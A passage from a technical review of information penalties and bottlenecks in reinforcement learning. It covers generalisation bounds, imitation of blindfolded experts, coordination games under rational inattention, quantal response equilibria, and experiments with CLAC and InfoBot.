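where Y is the correct answer. Conditioning on Y means that the bound counts only the information the task doesn't need. The condition holds if, for example, the designer trains the encoder on a separate dataset and then freezes it.

A learner may need a great deal of data even when a fixed encoder gives it only a few bits. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) shows that for some inputs with only 2 bits of entropy, reaching 1% error can take as many as 2¹⁰⁰ samples. Rare inputs add little entropy, but the learner may need an example of each.

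The conjecture is false when the encoder and the rest of the network are trained on the same data, which is the usual practice. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found that an encoder can memorise the training labels while its signal still counts as highly compressed, much like the list of odd strings. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a term to their bound for the information the encoder shares with the training data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of bits needed to write down the network's parameters limits this term. A short description of the parameters thus helps to guarantee generalisation in a way that a compressed signal alone does not.

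The bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues can be applied at any layer. At the output layer, the signal term disappears, leaving only the information between the whole network and its training data. A policy's action comes from its output layer, so the bound at that layer does not contain I(O;A).

Methods that compress Z usually add noise to it, but the bound for a noisy Z includes the entropy H(Z|O,Y), which rises with the noise. The proof also requires a bounded loss and, in its main form, finitely many possible inputs. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control the generalisation gap, "not the only or necessary way".

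### Experts who cannot see the task

Another approach limits the information available to the expert that an agent imitates. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from human demonstrators, who then had to explore to solve it. The team then trained a network to reproduce the demonstrators' actions from recordings that kept the unmasked images.

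The theorem bounds how far such a clone falls short of the best policy for each task. It assumes a deterministic expert, finitely many actions and a finite set of candidate policies. One term accounts for generalising from training tasks to new ones. It scales as √(I(T;Z)/m), where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I(T;Z) is how much information the expert's internal signal Z contains about the task T. Other terms account for the expert's mistakes, imperfect training and the limited number of demonstrations per task.

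The proof has a gap because it relies on the fixed-encoder theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues, which covers a learner that receives the compressed signal Z. The clone receives the full image, and nothing forces it to ignore what the expert couldn't see. Suppose "always go right" solves every maze, so the expert needs no information about the maze and I(T;Z) = 0. A clone could go right in every maze it recognises from training and left in all the others. It would match the demonstrations perfectly, and with enough of them per maze the stated bound would approach zero, yet the clone would fail in every new maze. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce such a clone, but the proof's assumptions don't rule it out.

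The experiments are better evidence than the proof. In a maze game, people demonstrated 2,000 runs through 100 mazes, either with a full view or with everything hidden except their immediate surroundings. On new mazes, the policy cloned from players with the full view scored 3.35, and the policy cloned from players with the limited view scored 6.37. Players with the limited view took longer routes, which produced about 103,000 steps of data against 57,000. But when the researchers added full-view demonstrations to reach 115,000 steps, the full-view policy's score rose only to 3.65.

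They also trained a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. In one experiment it learned from demonstrations with two shapes, a square and a star, and then tried two new ones. The experts saw an image that was clear, had random noise, or had the hole masked out.

| What the expert saw | Expert's success | Robot's success, plus-shaped peg | Robot's success, elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|
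| Clear image | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Low noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Medium noise | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| High noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Hiding information helped a lot, but adding more noise did not keep helping. At the highest noise level, the experts often failed. Zisselman and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration, and the blindfolded experts did cover more of the available positions. Under low noise, though, the variety of positions, measured by entropy, barely rose, from 3.17 to 3.26, while success with the plus-shaped peg rose from 20% to 96%.

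These results come from tests on new mazes and shapes, with no other agents present. The blindfold also changed what the clone learned to do, but the experiments did not penalise or measure the clone's own policy information. A policy that explores has to react to what it finds, so it might well use more information than one that heads straight for a goal.

### Keeping what the task needs

Any penalty on information removes something useful if it is strong enough. Nikolaou proves that, when each input has a unique best action a\*, a signal must carry at least H(a\*) bits about the input to allow the best decision every time. In one example, the input has 19 bits and the best decision needs 1. If four equally common types of partner each require a different response, the agent needs 2 bits about its partner. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, finds near-optimal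 reward under heavy compression in small problems, but only on the task used to build the compression.

Gu and colleagues try to specify which information to keep. In their model, each episode has a hidden context, such as the mass of a robot's body, and an encoder summarises the agent's recent experience in a code Z. The code is observation-sufficient if it keeps everything that the experience reveals about the context. It is control-sufficient in the weak sense if a policy that uses the code can get as much reward as one that knows the context. It is control-sufficient in the strong sense if it gives the correct value of every action in every context.

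An example from their paper shows how the two ideas differ. The context determines which of two actions earns +1 and which earns −1, and the agent gets a clue to the context that is right with probability p. A code that keeps the whole clue is observation-sufficient, but better compression cannot add information that the clue lacks. At p = 0.8, the agent therefore earns only 0.6 on average, against 1 for an agent that knows the context.

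They also claim that every strongly control-sufficient code is observation-sufficient. Their proof assumes that any two contexts differ in the value of at least one action, which isn't true in general. For example, two partners may stand on opposite sides of a corridor and be equally out of the way. A code that treats them as the same partner loses information about the context, but no reward. An agent that must work with many partners should discard this kind of detail.

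These definitions apply only to contexts that can occur under the assumed distribution. In robot-control tests that extended beyond the training range, the bottleneck method got the highest reward on three of six tasks, but a policy given the uncompressed experience outperformed it on the other three.

### When the novelty is a partner

Two sets of extra assumptions would make the inference valid for new partners. The first set makes the Xu–Raginsky bound apply. It requires that training and new partners be drawn independently from the same population, and that the designer fix the encoder before the agent meets any of them. If the encoder outputs one of k signals and the policy assigns one action to each, I(D;W) can't exceed k times the log of the number of actions. With 1,000 training partners, 8 signals (3 bits) and 4 actions, the bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.07. With 1,024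 signals (10 bits), it is 0.84, which is nearly useless. Under these assumptions, using fewer bits gives a better guarantee because it leaves fewer policies to choose from.

The other set allows a partner from outside the population, and uses I(O;A) itself. Low policy information in training does not by itself make an agent's behaviour stable. An agent that changes its action only on an observation with probability 0.1% uses about 0.011 bits. If a new partner produces that observation constantly, the agent's behaviour changes completely. So assume that the new partner makes no observation more than κ times as common as it was in training. The agent's average KL divergence from its habits p(a) is then at most κ × I(O;A). By Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a difference in probabilities, a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 satisfies

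reward with the new partner ≥ reward from habit alone − √(κ I(O;A)/2),

with information in nats. "Habit alone" means drawing actions from p(a) without looking at the observation. If I(O;A) is 0.02 nats and κ is 4, the agent loses at most 0.2 compared with its habits.

This guarantee is useful only if the habits suit the new partner, and a habit of picking green does not suit a partner that always picks purple.

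## Games and teams of information-limited agents

When several agents have an information penalty, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Those policies affect how much reward its actions earn. They also affect what it observes, and therefore how many bits its own policy uses.

If an agent copies its partner's last move, its policy information is 1 bit when the partner goes left half the time and 0.29 bits when the partner goes left 95% of the time. A partner that becomes more predictable therefore lowers this agent's penalty, but is not rewarded for doing so if each agent is penalised only for its own information. The penalty is measured relative to the agent's marginal action distribution p(a), which also shifts during training whenever the partner's policy does. This adds to the non-stationarity that multi-agent learning already has.

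The usual way to analyse such a situation is to look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Here each agent tries to maximise its expected reward minus β times its own policy information.

### Summed and joint information

A designer can penalise a team's use of information in two ways. They can penalise the sum of each agent's policy information, I(Oᵢ;Aᵢ), or they can treat the team as a single agent and penalise the joint information, I(O;A), where O is everything the agents observe and A is the list of all their actions.

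If each agent acts only on its own observation and its own private randomness, then the uncertainty left in the actions once O is known is just the sum of the agents' separate uncertainties:

I(O;A) = H(A) − Σ H(Aᵢ|Oᵢ).

The summed information contains the same last term:

Σ I(Oᵢ;Aᵢ) = Σ H(Aᵢ) − Σ H(Aᵢ|Oᵢ).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

Σ I(Oᵢ;Aᵢ) − I(O;A) = Σ H(Aᵢ) − H(A).

The right-hand side is the total correlation of the actions, which measures how coordinated they are. It is never negative, so the sum is at least as large as the joint information. (The identity fails if the agents share a source of randomness outside their observations. Two agents that follow the same hidden coin have coordinated actions, but both their summed and their joint information are zero.)

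Suppose two agents see the same fair coin and both copy it. Each uses 1 bit, so the sum is 2 bits. The pair of actions is either heads-heads or tails-tails, which reveals only 1 bit about the coin. The 1-bit difference is the total correlation between the actions. With ten agents, the sum would be 10 bits and the joint information still 1 bit.

The choice between the summed and joint penalties can determine whether a team coordinates on what it sees. Suppose the pair earns a shared reward of 1 when both match the coin, and β is 0.5 per nat, so each bit lowers the objective by about 0.35. Copying the coin perfectly then scores 0.307 under the summed penalty and 0.653 under the joint penalty. Always calling heads scores 0.5 under either, so it beats perfect copying only under the summed penalty.

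Under the joint penalty, once one agent copies the coin exactly, a second agent can react to the same coin without increasing the penalty. This helps if the coin matters, but if the coin is a quirk of the training partners, the penalty gives the second agent no reason to ignore it. The joint penalty is also harder to compute. For ten agents with five actions each, the designer would need to estimate the frequencies of about 9.8 million action combinations, compared with 50 frequencies for the summed penalty.

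### A matching game for two players

Now let each player maximise its own net payoff. Both see a state that is "left" or "right" with equal probability, and each earns 1 only if both choose the matching action. If your partner matches the state with probability q, then the matching action is worth q to you and the other action is worth nothing. The single-agent formula then says to match with probability 1/(1 + exp(−q/β)). If both players do the same, q must satisfy

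q = 1/(1 + exp(−q/β)).

This equation has one solution for each β, but both players can also ignore the state. If your partner always goes left, you can't earn anything when the state is "right", so the most you can earn is 0.5. Always going left earns that without using any information, so "both always left" is an equilibrium at every β. So is "both always right".

| β, per nat | Chance that each player matches, q | Chance that both match, q² | Information per player, in bits | Net payoff if both pay attention | Net payoff if both always go left |
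|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.434 | 0.07 | 0.383 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.844 | 0.712 | 0.38 | 0.582 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.86 | 0.812 | 0.5 |

A single agent in the earlier matching task was right 73.1% of the time at β = 1. Here each player is right only 65.9% of the time, because one player's mistakes make attention less valuable to the other, who then makes more mistakes, and so on. Attention does better than a fixed habit only when β is below about 0.63.

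The players can get stuck with the worse behaviour on either side of that threshold. At β = 0.25 both would be better off if they both paid attention, but a player whose partner always goes left gains nothing by being the only one to do so. At β = 1 both would be better off with a fixed habit, but a player whose partner pays attention nets 0.383 by also paying attention and only 0.330 by always going left.

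The equilibrium the players reach depends on how they learn. Suppose they take turns switching to their best response, with p(a) fully adjusted each time. At β = 0.25, two players who start by choosing at random quickly learn to pay attention to the state, and a small bias towards left or right disappears. But if one of them starts out ignoring the state and going left more than about 83% of the time, the other's best response is to always go left. At β = 1 the attentive equilibrium is unstable, because each best response roughly doubles any small bias until both players always go left or both always go right.

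In this game, the stronger penalty produces policies that use fewer bits but work worse with new partners in cross-play. At β = 1, about half the runs would settle on "always left" and half on "always right", so a pair from different runs would earn either 0.5 or nothing, averaging 0.25. At β = 0.25, players who learned to use the state would earn 0.962 with partners from any other such run, because the state determines the right action for all of them.

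### Rational inattention in games

Economists had found this kind of multiplicity in games where acquiring information reduces a player's payoff. In *Coordination with flexible information acquisition*, Ming Yang (2015) studied two investors who must each decide whether to join a project with an uncertain return θ. Each earns θ if both invest. One who invests alone earns θ − r, and staying out earns 0. Each investor can choose any kind of signal about θ, but their payoff is reduced in proportion to the mutual information between θ and the signal. Each needs only a signal that recommends whether to invest, so the penalty is effectively on policy information.

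Yang found that a small enough penalty on information makes efficient coordination possible, but also creates multiple equilibria. Suppose r is 1 and your partner invests whenever θ is above 0.3. Investing when θ is just below 0.3 loses you about 0.7, and investing just above it gains you about 0.3. If the penalty on information is small enough, your best response is to use nearly the same cut-off as your partner. The same argument works for any cut-off between 0 and 1, although both investors would do best with a cut-off of 0.

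Global games, which are older models of the same problem, lead to a different result. In a version in Yang's dissertation, *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations* (2012), each player sees θ plus some noise and can give up some payoff to reduce the noise. As the payoff needed for a given reduction shrinks, only one equilibrium remains, and it is inefficient. The noise is the same at every value of θ, so the players can't concentrate their attention around a shared cut-off.

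The multiplicity comes partly from using mutual information as the cost. *Coordination and Continuous Choice* notes that under this cost, a player's behaviour may jump wherever the payoffs jump, however close together the two states are. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* shows that if such jumps have infinite cost, a single equilibrium remains as the cost of information becomes small. Players in this equilibrium act as if every proportion of others investing were equally likely. In a large group where the loss r scales with the share of people who stay out, they would invest only when θ is above r/2, and miss the gains available below that. Mutual information ignores how close states are to each other, which is also why it gave a simple rule and an arbitrary list of distances the same cost in the braking example.

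In both Yang's game and the matching game, a player's information is worth more when the partner is informed too. Hellwig and Veldkamp show in *Knowing What Others Know* that this holds generally in large games where players want to do what others do. Where players want to act differently from others, they prefer to learn different things. A penalty on information could therefore have opposite effects on teams that have to meet in one place and teams that have to spread out.

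This literature gives some support to the hope that an information limit makes agents depend less on each other. For games in which each player's best action is a linear function of the others' actions, Yang proves that limiting information is equivalent to leaving it unlimited but weakening the players' effects on one another. This equivalence describes behaviour in equilibrium, where all players have already adapted to each other, so it doesn't cover a new partner with different habits.

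Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, look for predictions that don't depend on the exact cost of information. They assume only that more informative signals cost strictly more and that players can choose any signal. They prove that a pattern of behaviour is possible under some such cost if and only if it meets two conditions. Both can be stated in terms of a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player. The first condition, obedience, is that no player gains by disobeying. The second, separation, is that if two recommendations lead a player to different beliefs, no single action is a best response to both beliefs. If one were, the player could take that action in both cases and save the cost of telling them apart.

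In their example, Ann and Bob can each fund project A, fund project B, or leave their money in the market. If they fund the same project, each earns 2 if it is the better one and 1 if it isn't. Otherwise both earn 0. Suppose they always make the same choice, sometimes funding a project and sometimes staying in the market. Each is willing to match the other, so the pattern is obedient. But when Bob stays in the market, Ann earns 0 whether or not she funds the project. She could therefore fund it every time without losing anything, so she has no reason to pay to find out what Bob is doing. The pattern therefore can't arise when information is costly.

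Such cases are rare. If the market's return falls even slightly, no obedient pattern includes staying in the market, so obedience alone excludes the pattern above. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, every obedient pattern can be approximated by one that also satisfies separation. So we can usually infer very little about what players will do from the mere fact that information is costly. Predictions about a team trained with an information penalty have to be based on the specific penalty and task.

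Costly information has a clearer effect on net payoffs. Denti and Ravid show that a player's payoff after information costs is at most the payoff before those costs and at least the most the player could get from one fixed action. In the matching game at β = 1, the upper limit is 0.434, the lower limit is 0.330, and the players net 0.383.

*An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) uses the mutual-information cost, with a separate rate for each player, in a framework for estimating games from data.

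### Quantal response equilibrium

Replacing the adaptive default p(a) with a fixed uniform one turns the penalty into an entropy bonus and the equilibrium into a quantal response equilibrium, a well-known concept from behavioural economics in which players choose better actions more often but not always. In its usual logit form, each player's probability of taking an action is proportional to exp(U/β), where U is the action's expected payoff given how the others play. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) explain in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that this form is equivalent to players maximising their payoff plus an entropy bonus.

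The default makes a large difference in the matching game. With a uniform default, "always left" is no longer an equilibrium, because every action must have nonzero probability. The equation for q still holds, and its single solution is now the only equilibrium at any β. At β = 1 the players get a reward of 0.434, when a fixed habit would give them 0.5, but separate training runs would reach the same equilibrium.

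An entropy bonus doesn't always prevent clashing conventions, though. Suppose there is no state to observe, and two players each earn 1 for picking the same colour. At β = 0.25, there is one equilibrium where both players pick green 98% of the time and another where both pick purple 98% of the time. These two disappear when β reaches 0.5, leaving only the equilibrium where both players pick at random and match half the time. If matching earned 2 instead of 1, they would disappear when β reached 1.

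As this example suggests, how much randomness is needed to make a game well behaved depends on its payoffs, which a designer may not know. Mazumdar and colleagues remove that dependence by also making the players risk-averse about each other. Each player imagines an adversary that replaces the other players and tries to minimise the player's payoff, but pays a penalty for straying from how they really play. With the KL divergence as the penalty, the player's objective is

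min over p of { U(π, p) + (1/τ) KL(p || π′) } + ε H(π),

where π is the player's own policy, π′ is the others' actual policy, p is the adversary's version of it, and ε is the weight of the entropy bonus. A larger τ gives the adversary more freedom and so makes the player more cautious. The KL term here limits how the imagined partner may differ from the real one. It places no limit on how much information the player uses.

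The proof treats the adversaries as extra players and uses no-regret learning, in which a player's average payoff over time comes to match that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For two players, the averaged policies form a risk-averse equilibrium if ε₁ε₂ is at least the product of two numbers that depend only on the players' attitudes to risk, not on the game's payoffs. This condition doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

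Mazumdar and colleagues also extend the result to games with a fixed number of steps. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, give conditions on risk aversion and randomness under which a two-player one-step game has a unique equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payoffs. Under further conditions, which also involve how later rewards are discounted, they prove that a form of Q-learning converges in games with no fixed end. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) seeks the same equilibrium with an actor-critic method, and *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) seeks it by applying the equilibrium condition at each stage of the game.

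Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games*, model very large groups with a mean-field approximation, in which one typical agent responds to the distribution of everyone else's states. They compare several equilibria in which the agent picks actions by the same exponential rule but values the future differently. In one, the agent assumes it will act perfectly from then on; in another, it accounts for its own future randomness; and in a third, it also counts future entropy bonuses as rewards. All of them approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium (one without any penalty or bonus) as the randomness vanishes, and uniformly random play as it grows. The researchers also adapt two standard learning methods to compute these equilibria, and show that the simpler one works under certain assumptions.

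Yang's results, and those of Denti and Ravid, describe equilibria but give no training procedure that reaches them. The convergence proofs give such procedures, but an equilibrium only guarantees that each policy is a good response to the others in it. A proof of convergence therefore doesn't show how well an agent will do with a partner whose policy is not part of that equilibrium.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give an example where this matters. Two players each choose whether to work. Both earn 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. With an entropy weight of 0.2 and no risk aversion, the game has one equilibrium in which the players share the work and two in which one player free-rides. Solving for a free-riding equilibrium gives a worker who works 88% of the time and a free-rider who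 works 20% of the time. Together they get the job done 91% of the time, but two free-riders from separate runs would do so only 35% of the time. As the risk-aversion parameter τ rises past a threshold, both free-riding equilibria merge into the one where the players share the work. Qu and colleagues prove that, in symmetric two-player games of this kind, enough risk aversion rules out any given degree of free-riding.

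They then tested the idea with partners the agents had not met. In a simplified cooking game where agents are penalised for moving, standard training with an entropy bonus produced a free-rider in all 30 runs, and performance fell sharply in cross-play. With risk aversion added, both agents contributed, and they performed about as well in cross-play as with their original partners. They also trained language models to solve maths problems by debating in pairs. In all six pairings, risk aversion raised the rate at which both models ended with the right answer, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. These tests show generalisation to new partners, but the method achieves it by preparing each agent for a less helpful partner and does not push the agent to use fewer bits.

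### Decentralised policies as compression

In a team, an agent may lack information simply because it can't see what the others see. Dobbe, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2017), in *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat this as a compression problem. A central computer that sees the whole state x works out the best action u\*ᵢ for each agent i. Each agent then learns to imitate its part of the solution with an action ûᵢ that depends only on its local view xᵢ. By the data-processing inequality,

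I(ûᵢ; u\*ⱼ) ≤ I(xᵢ; u\*ⱼ) and I(ûᵢ; ûⱼ) ≤ I(xᵢ; xⱼ).

According to the first inequality, an agent's action can't reveal more about the ideal actions than its local view does. The second limits coordination. For two agents, the total correlation is the mutual information between their actions, which can't exceed the information their views share. If their views are independent, their actions will be too, however long they train together. Rate-distortion theory turns these limits into a lower bound on the average error.

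When all variables are Gaussian and the error is squared, the bound gives a smallest possible error of 1 − ρ² times the variance of the ideal action, where ρ is the correlation between the agent's view and that action. For ρ = 0.8, the view carries 0.74 bits about the ideal action, and 36% of the variance remains as error. The actions of the best local policy then have 80% of the ideal action's standard deviation. An agent with a less informative view stays closer to its average action, much as an agent with an information penalty stays closer to its habits.

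Dobbe and colleagues tested such policies on a model of an electricity network in Arizona with 129 nodes, 53 of which could adjust their output to steady the voltage. On data held back from training, the local policies were on average only 0.15% worse than the central solution and at most 1.6% worse, and they never broke the voltage limits. In this task, the local views evidently contained nearly everything the agents needed. But the method treats each moment as a separate problem, and Dobbe and colleagues warn that applying the policies repeatedly could make a system unstable.

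They also ask which other nodes an agent should hear from if its own view isn't enough. They prove that the error bound is lowest when the chosen nodes, together with the agent's own view, carry the most information about the ideal action. The error itself may not be the lowest, because bits don't measure how large a mistake is. Suppose the ideal action is a whole number from 0 to 15, all equally likely. One neighbour knows the last three of its four binary digits, and another knows only the first digit. The first neighbour provides 3 bits but leaves a mean squared error of 16, since the agent can't tell 2 from 10. The second provides 1 bit and leaves an error of 5.25.

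Imitating the central solution can be the wrong goal, as Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each player in the matching game has a private reading of the state that is right 60% of the time, independently of the other's. A central planner who knew the state would tell both players to match it. Each player can best imitate that plan by following its own reading, but then both match the state only 36% of the time. If both ignore their readings and always go left, they succeed half the time.

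### Specialists and coordinators

A team can also divide a task that is too large for any one member. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, model this with some agents that select which other agent will handle an input and others that choose the final action. Each agent has its own information limit, measured against its own default policy, which adapts to the inputs the agent receives. An agent counts as fully specialised if its default policy always picks the same action, and as unspecialised if that policy is uniform.

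Their main illustration is a call centre that receives 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subcategories of four. The ideal answer to a call is worth 1. An answer meant for another call in the same subcategory is worth 0.85, one from the other subcategory of the same topic is worth 0.7, and one from another topic is worth 0. A single agent would need log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, to answer every call ideally. A chain of agents could split this into 1.6 bits for the topic, 1 bit for the subcategory and 2 bits for the answer, so that no agent handles more than 2 bits.

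Gottwald and Braun gave the first agent 1.6 bits and nine others 0.1 bits each. In the best strict hierarchy, the first agent sorted calls by topic, three agents below it chose the subcategory, and six specialists each picked from four answers. Most of the value comes from getting the topic right, since even a random choice among that topic's eight answers is then worth 0.79 on average. When Gottwald and Braun cut the first agent to 1 bit and raised the second to 0.5, the hierarchy did worse than a design in which two selectors sort each call independently, because the first agent could no longer tell all three topics apart.

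The example also shows why low policy information doesn't make an agent easy to reassign. A specialist with 0.1 bits of policy information does well because the agents above it send only the calls that suit its habits. If it took over a colleague's topic, its usual answers would be useless until its habits changed.

They then compared all designs with up to three steps and ten agents on 12 kinds of task under 148 sets of limits. Hierarchies of coordinators and specialists mostly did best, as long as every agent could see the original input. Designs did worse when some agents received only another agent's summary. The method can settle on a local optimum, and most agents in the comparison had equal limits, which favours designs that spread the work evenly. Each design was also optimised for the task it was scored on, so the comparison covers efficiency but not performance under new conditions.

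Specialisation can also emerge through learning. In *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*, Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019) trained a selector and several experts together, using running averages of their past behaviour as defaults. The selector learned to favour the expert with the highest reward after a penalty for information use. In three artificial classification tasks, each expert could draw only a straight boundary between classes, but the selector learned to divide the inputs so that straight boundaries were enough. Adding experts increased both the system's accuracy and the information it used.

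## Experiments with a single agent in a changed environment

The hope that an information penalty would help agents cope with new teammates came from single-agent experiments. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups trained an agent under some limit on information, then changed the friction in its joints, the weight of its body or the layout of its maze. The first algorithms of this kind aimed only to learn faster in an environment that stays the same.

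### Faster learning in a fixed environment

Q-learning estimates Q(o,a), the total future reward of taking action a on observation o, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Soft Q-learning adds an entropy bonus, which amounts to a uniform default policy. In 2019, Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced that default with a running average of the agent's own behaviour. After each step, the estimate of p(a) becomes

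(1 − α) p(a) + α π(a|o),

where α is a small learning rate. The policy follows the exponential formula from the one-step theory, with Q(o,a) in place of the reward. When the agent explores, it draws an action from p(a) instead of choosing uniformly.

The penalty fades during training. In their grid worlds, Grau-Moya and colleagues set β to 1,000 divided by the number of training rounds, so it fell from 1 per nat after 1,000 rounds to 0.004 after 250,000. At 0.004, an advantage of 0.1 in Q multiplies an action's odds by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so the agent's habits hardly matter. The researchers chose this kind of schedule so that the penalty wouldn't hold back final performance, but it also leaves the finished policy close to an unpenalised one.

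In a long corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, the method clearly outperformed both ordinary and soft Q-learning. In a square grid where the agent had to go left exactly once, all three did about equally well. On 19 Atari games, scored so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100, the method's mean score was 413, against 389 for soft Q-learning and 356 for a standard deep Q-network. It was the best of the three on 11 games but the worst on Alien, where it scored 40 against the standard network's 102. These figures use each agent's best point in training, which Grau-Moya and colleagues admit is not a very robust measure. They also gave soft Q-learning the same habit-based exploration on eight games, and it still did worse than the method, so exploration explains only a small part of the gain.

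They say the method might fail when an action is essential once but usually punished, because the agent may stop trying it before finding out where it is useful.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the idea to continuous actions. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that trains a critic and a stochastic policy with an entropy bonus. They added a network that learns the distribution of actions in the agent's stored experience without seeing the observations, and used it as p(a). On simulated robots, with ten training runs per task, their version beat SAC consistently on the simpler bodies and by a wide margin on a four-legged "ant". On other complex bodies it didn't always help. They suggest this is because the penalty favours actions close to past ones, which may not be the best.

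Both papers score agents on the same tasks used in training. Their results are evidence that the penalty can speed up learning, but they don't measure generalisation.

### The Capacity-Limited Actor-Critic

Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, kept the penalty on throughout training and then changed the environment. Their Capacity-Limited Actor-Critic (CLAC), which the group also adapted for multi-agent games, is SAC with the entropy bonus replaced by an information penalty. The value of an observation is

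V(o) = E[Q(o,a) − β log(π(a|o)/p(a))].

Since Q includes the value of later observations, the agent counts future information penalties as well as future rewards. It therefore has a reason to avoid situations that take many bits to handle, as the earlier agent did when it chose the corridor over the gate.

CLAC approximates p(a) with a single Gaussian. Suppose the current estimate has mean m and variance v, and the policy on the latest observation has mean μ and variance σ². The update, after a little algebra, is

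new mean = (1 − α) m + α μ,

new variance = (1 − α) v + α σ² + α(1 − α)(μ − m)².

The last term widens the estimate when the agent does something unusual. If m = 0, v = σ² = 0.04, μ = 1 and α = 0.1, the mean moves to 0.1 and the variance rises to 0.13.

Malloy and colleagues argue that this estimate approaches the true marginal with enough experience, but it may match the marginal's mean and variance without matching its shape. Suppose a car steers hard left (−1) on half of its observations and hard right (+1) on the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each case. Its true policy information is almost exactly 1 bit. The Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance is centred on going straight ahead, which the car never does, and gives a penalty of ½ log₂(101), or about 3.3 bits. This agrees with the rule that any default policy gives an upper bound, but it means that CLAC over-penalises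 policies that switch between distinct actions.

The effect of a fixed β also depends on the scale of the rewards. If you multiply every reward by 10, the same β has a tenth of its former effect. Malloy and colleagues therefore describe a version that sets a target C for the policy's information and adjusts β during training, raising it when the estimated information is above C and lowering it when the estimate is below. Their printed formula subtracts log π(a|o) from itself, which is presumably a misprint, since one of the two terms should be log p(a). The coefficients they list for their experiments are fixed, so the experiments don't show how well the automatic version works.

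Their first test was a chain of five states. In each state the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the closer the number is to that state's hidden value, the more likely the agent is to move on. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the end. Every 50,000 steps, they redrew the hidden values from the same Beta distribution. They trained 48 agents with each algorithm, for a million steps according to the main text.

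CLAC did worse than the other methods just after a redraw, but it relearned quickly and overtook them. Wu and Sims later found a different pattern in their grid worlds, where a stronger penalty reduced the initial drop but lowered the eventual return.

The distribution of hidden values in the chain explains much of CLAC's advantage. It has a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.075, so nearly all the values fall between about 0.14 and 0.44. An agent that always answers 0.29 uses no information and is rarely far wrong. CLAC pulls the agent towards its average past action, which is near 0.29, while SAC's bonus favours spreading actions over the whole range. Malloy and colleagues designed this environment "to showcase the difference" between the algorithms. If the redraws had instead moved the hidden values to around 0.7, the pull towards the average past action would have hurt CLAC.

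The second set of tests used two simulated robots: a double pendulum that the agent has to balance (20 agents) and an ant that has to walk (8 agents). The agents were trained under normal physics, then tested with altered friction, mass, motor force and gravity. These parameters were within 95–105% of normal in the milder test and at 90–95% or 105–110% in the harder one. Malloy and colleagues report that CLAC kept its high performance in both tests while the performance of the other methods fell considerably, and that the difference was clearer for the ant.

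Several things weaken this result:

- The rival that represents Grau-Moya and colleagues' method is really CLAC with a fading penalty and some random actions.
- The main text and the supplement disagree about the conditions. For the pendulum, the supplement lists a single range of 90–110%. For the ant, it lets the motor force vary by up to 24%.
- They also disagree about how the coefficients were chosen. The main text gives a search from 0 to 2 on the unchanged task, and the supplement gives 0 to 5. One passage in the supplement suggests a separate search for the generalisation tests, which would mean that the test conditions were no longer new.
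- The results are rewards. Malloy and colleagues don't report how many bits the finished policies used, so the experiment doesn't establish that the better policies were the ones with less information.

Later work on a similar ant in a different simulator is also somewhat at odds with the CLAC result. Eysenbach and colleagues changed mass and friction much more than earlier studies had, because they found that standard reinforcement learning already coped with smaller changes. Both findings may be right, since the simulators and the trained agents differed, but they make it hard to know how serious a problem CLAC was solving.

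### Limiting an internal signal

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) restricts the information in a signal inside the network, limiting only what the agent uses about its goal. Its objective subtracts β × I(A;G|S), where I(A;G|S) is the information that the action A gives about the goal G once the state S is known. The default policy is the agent's behaviour in each state, averaged over goals. Because this default can depend on the state, the agent can use any amount of information about everything except the goal.

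In a T-shaped maze where the goal is equally likely to be at either end of the bar, the agent needs no information about the goal while it moves up the stem, because the best action is the same for both goals. At the junction it needs 1 bit. Goyal and colleagues call places like the junction decision states. In practice, they pass the goal through a noisy signal Z and penalise the information Z contains about the goal. By the data-processing inequality, this also limits the information about the goal in the action.

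They trained agents to find an object in one of several connected rooms, and then made the rooms larger.

| Agent | Success in larger rooms | Success in the largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot's network with β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot with the penalty | 81% | 61% |

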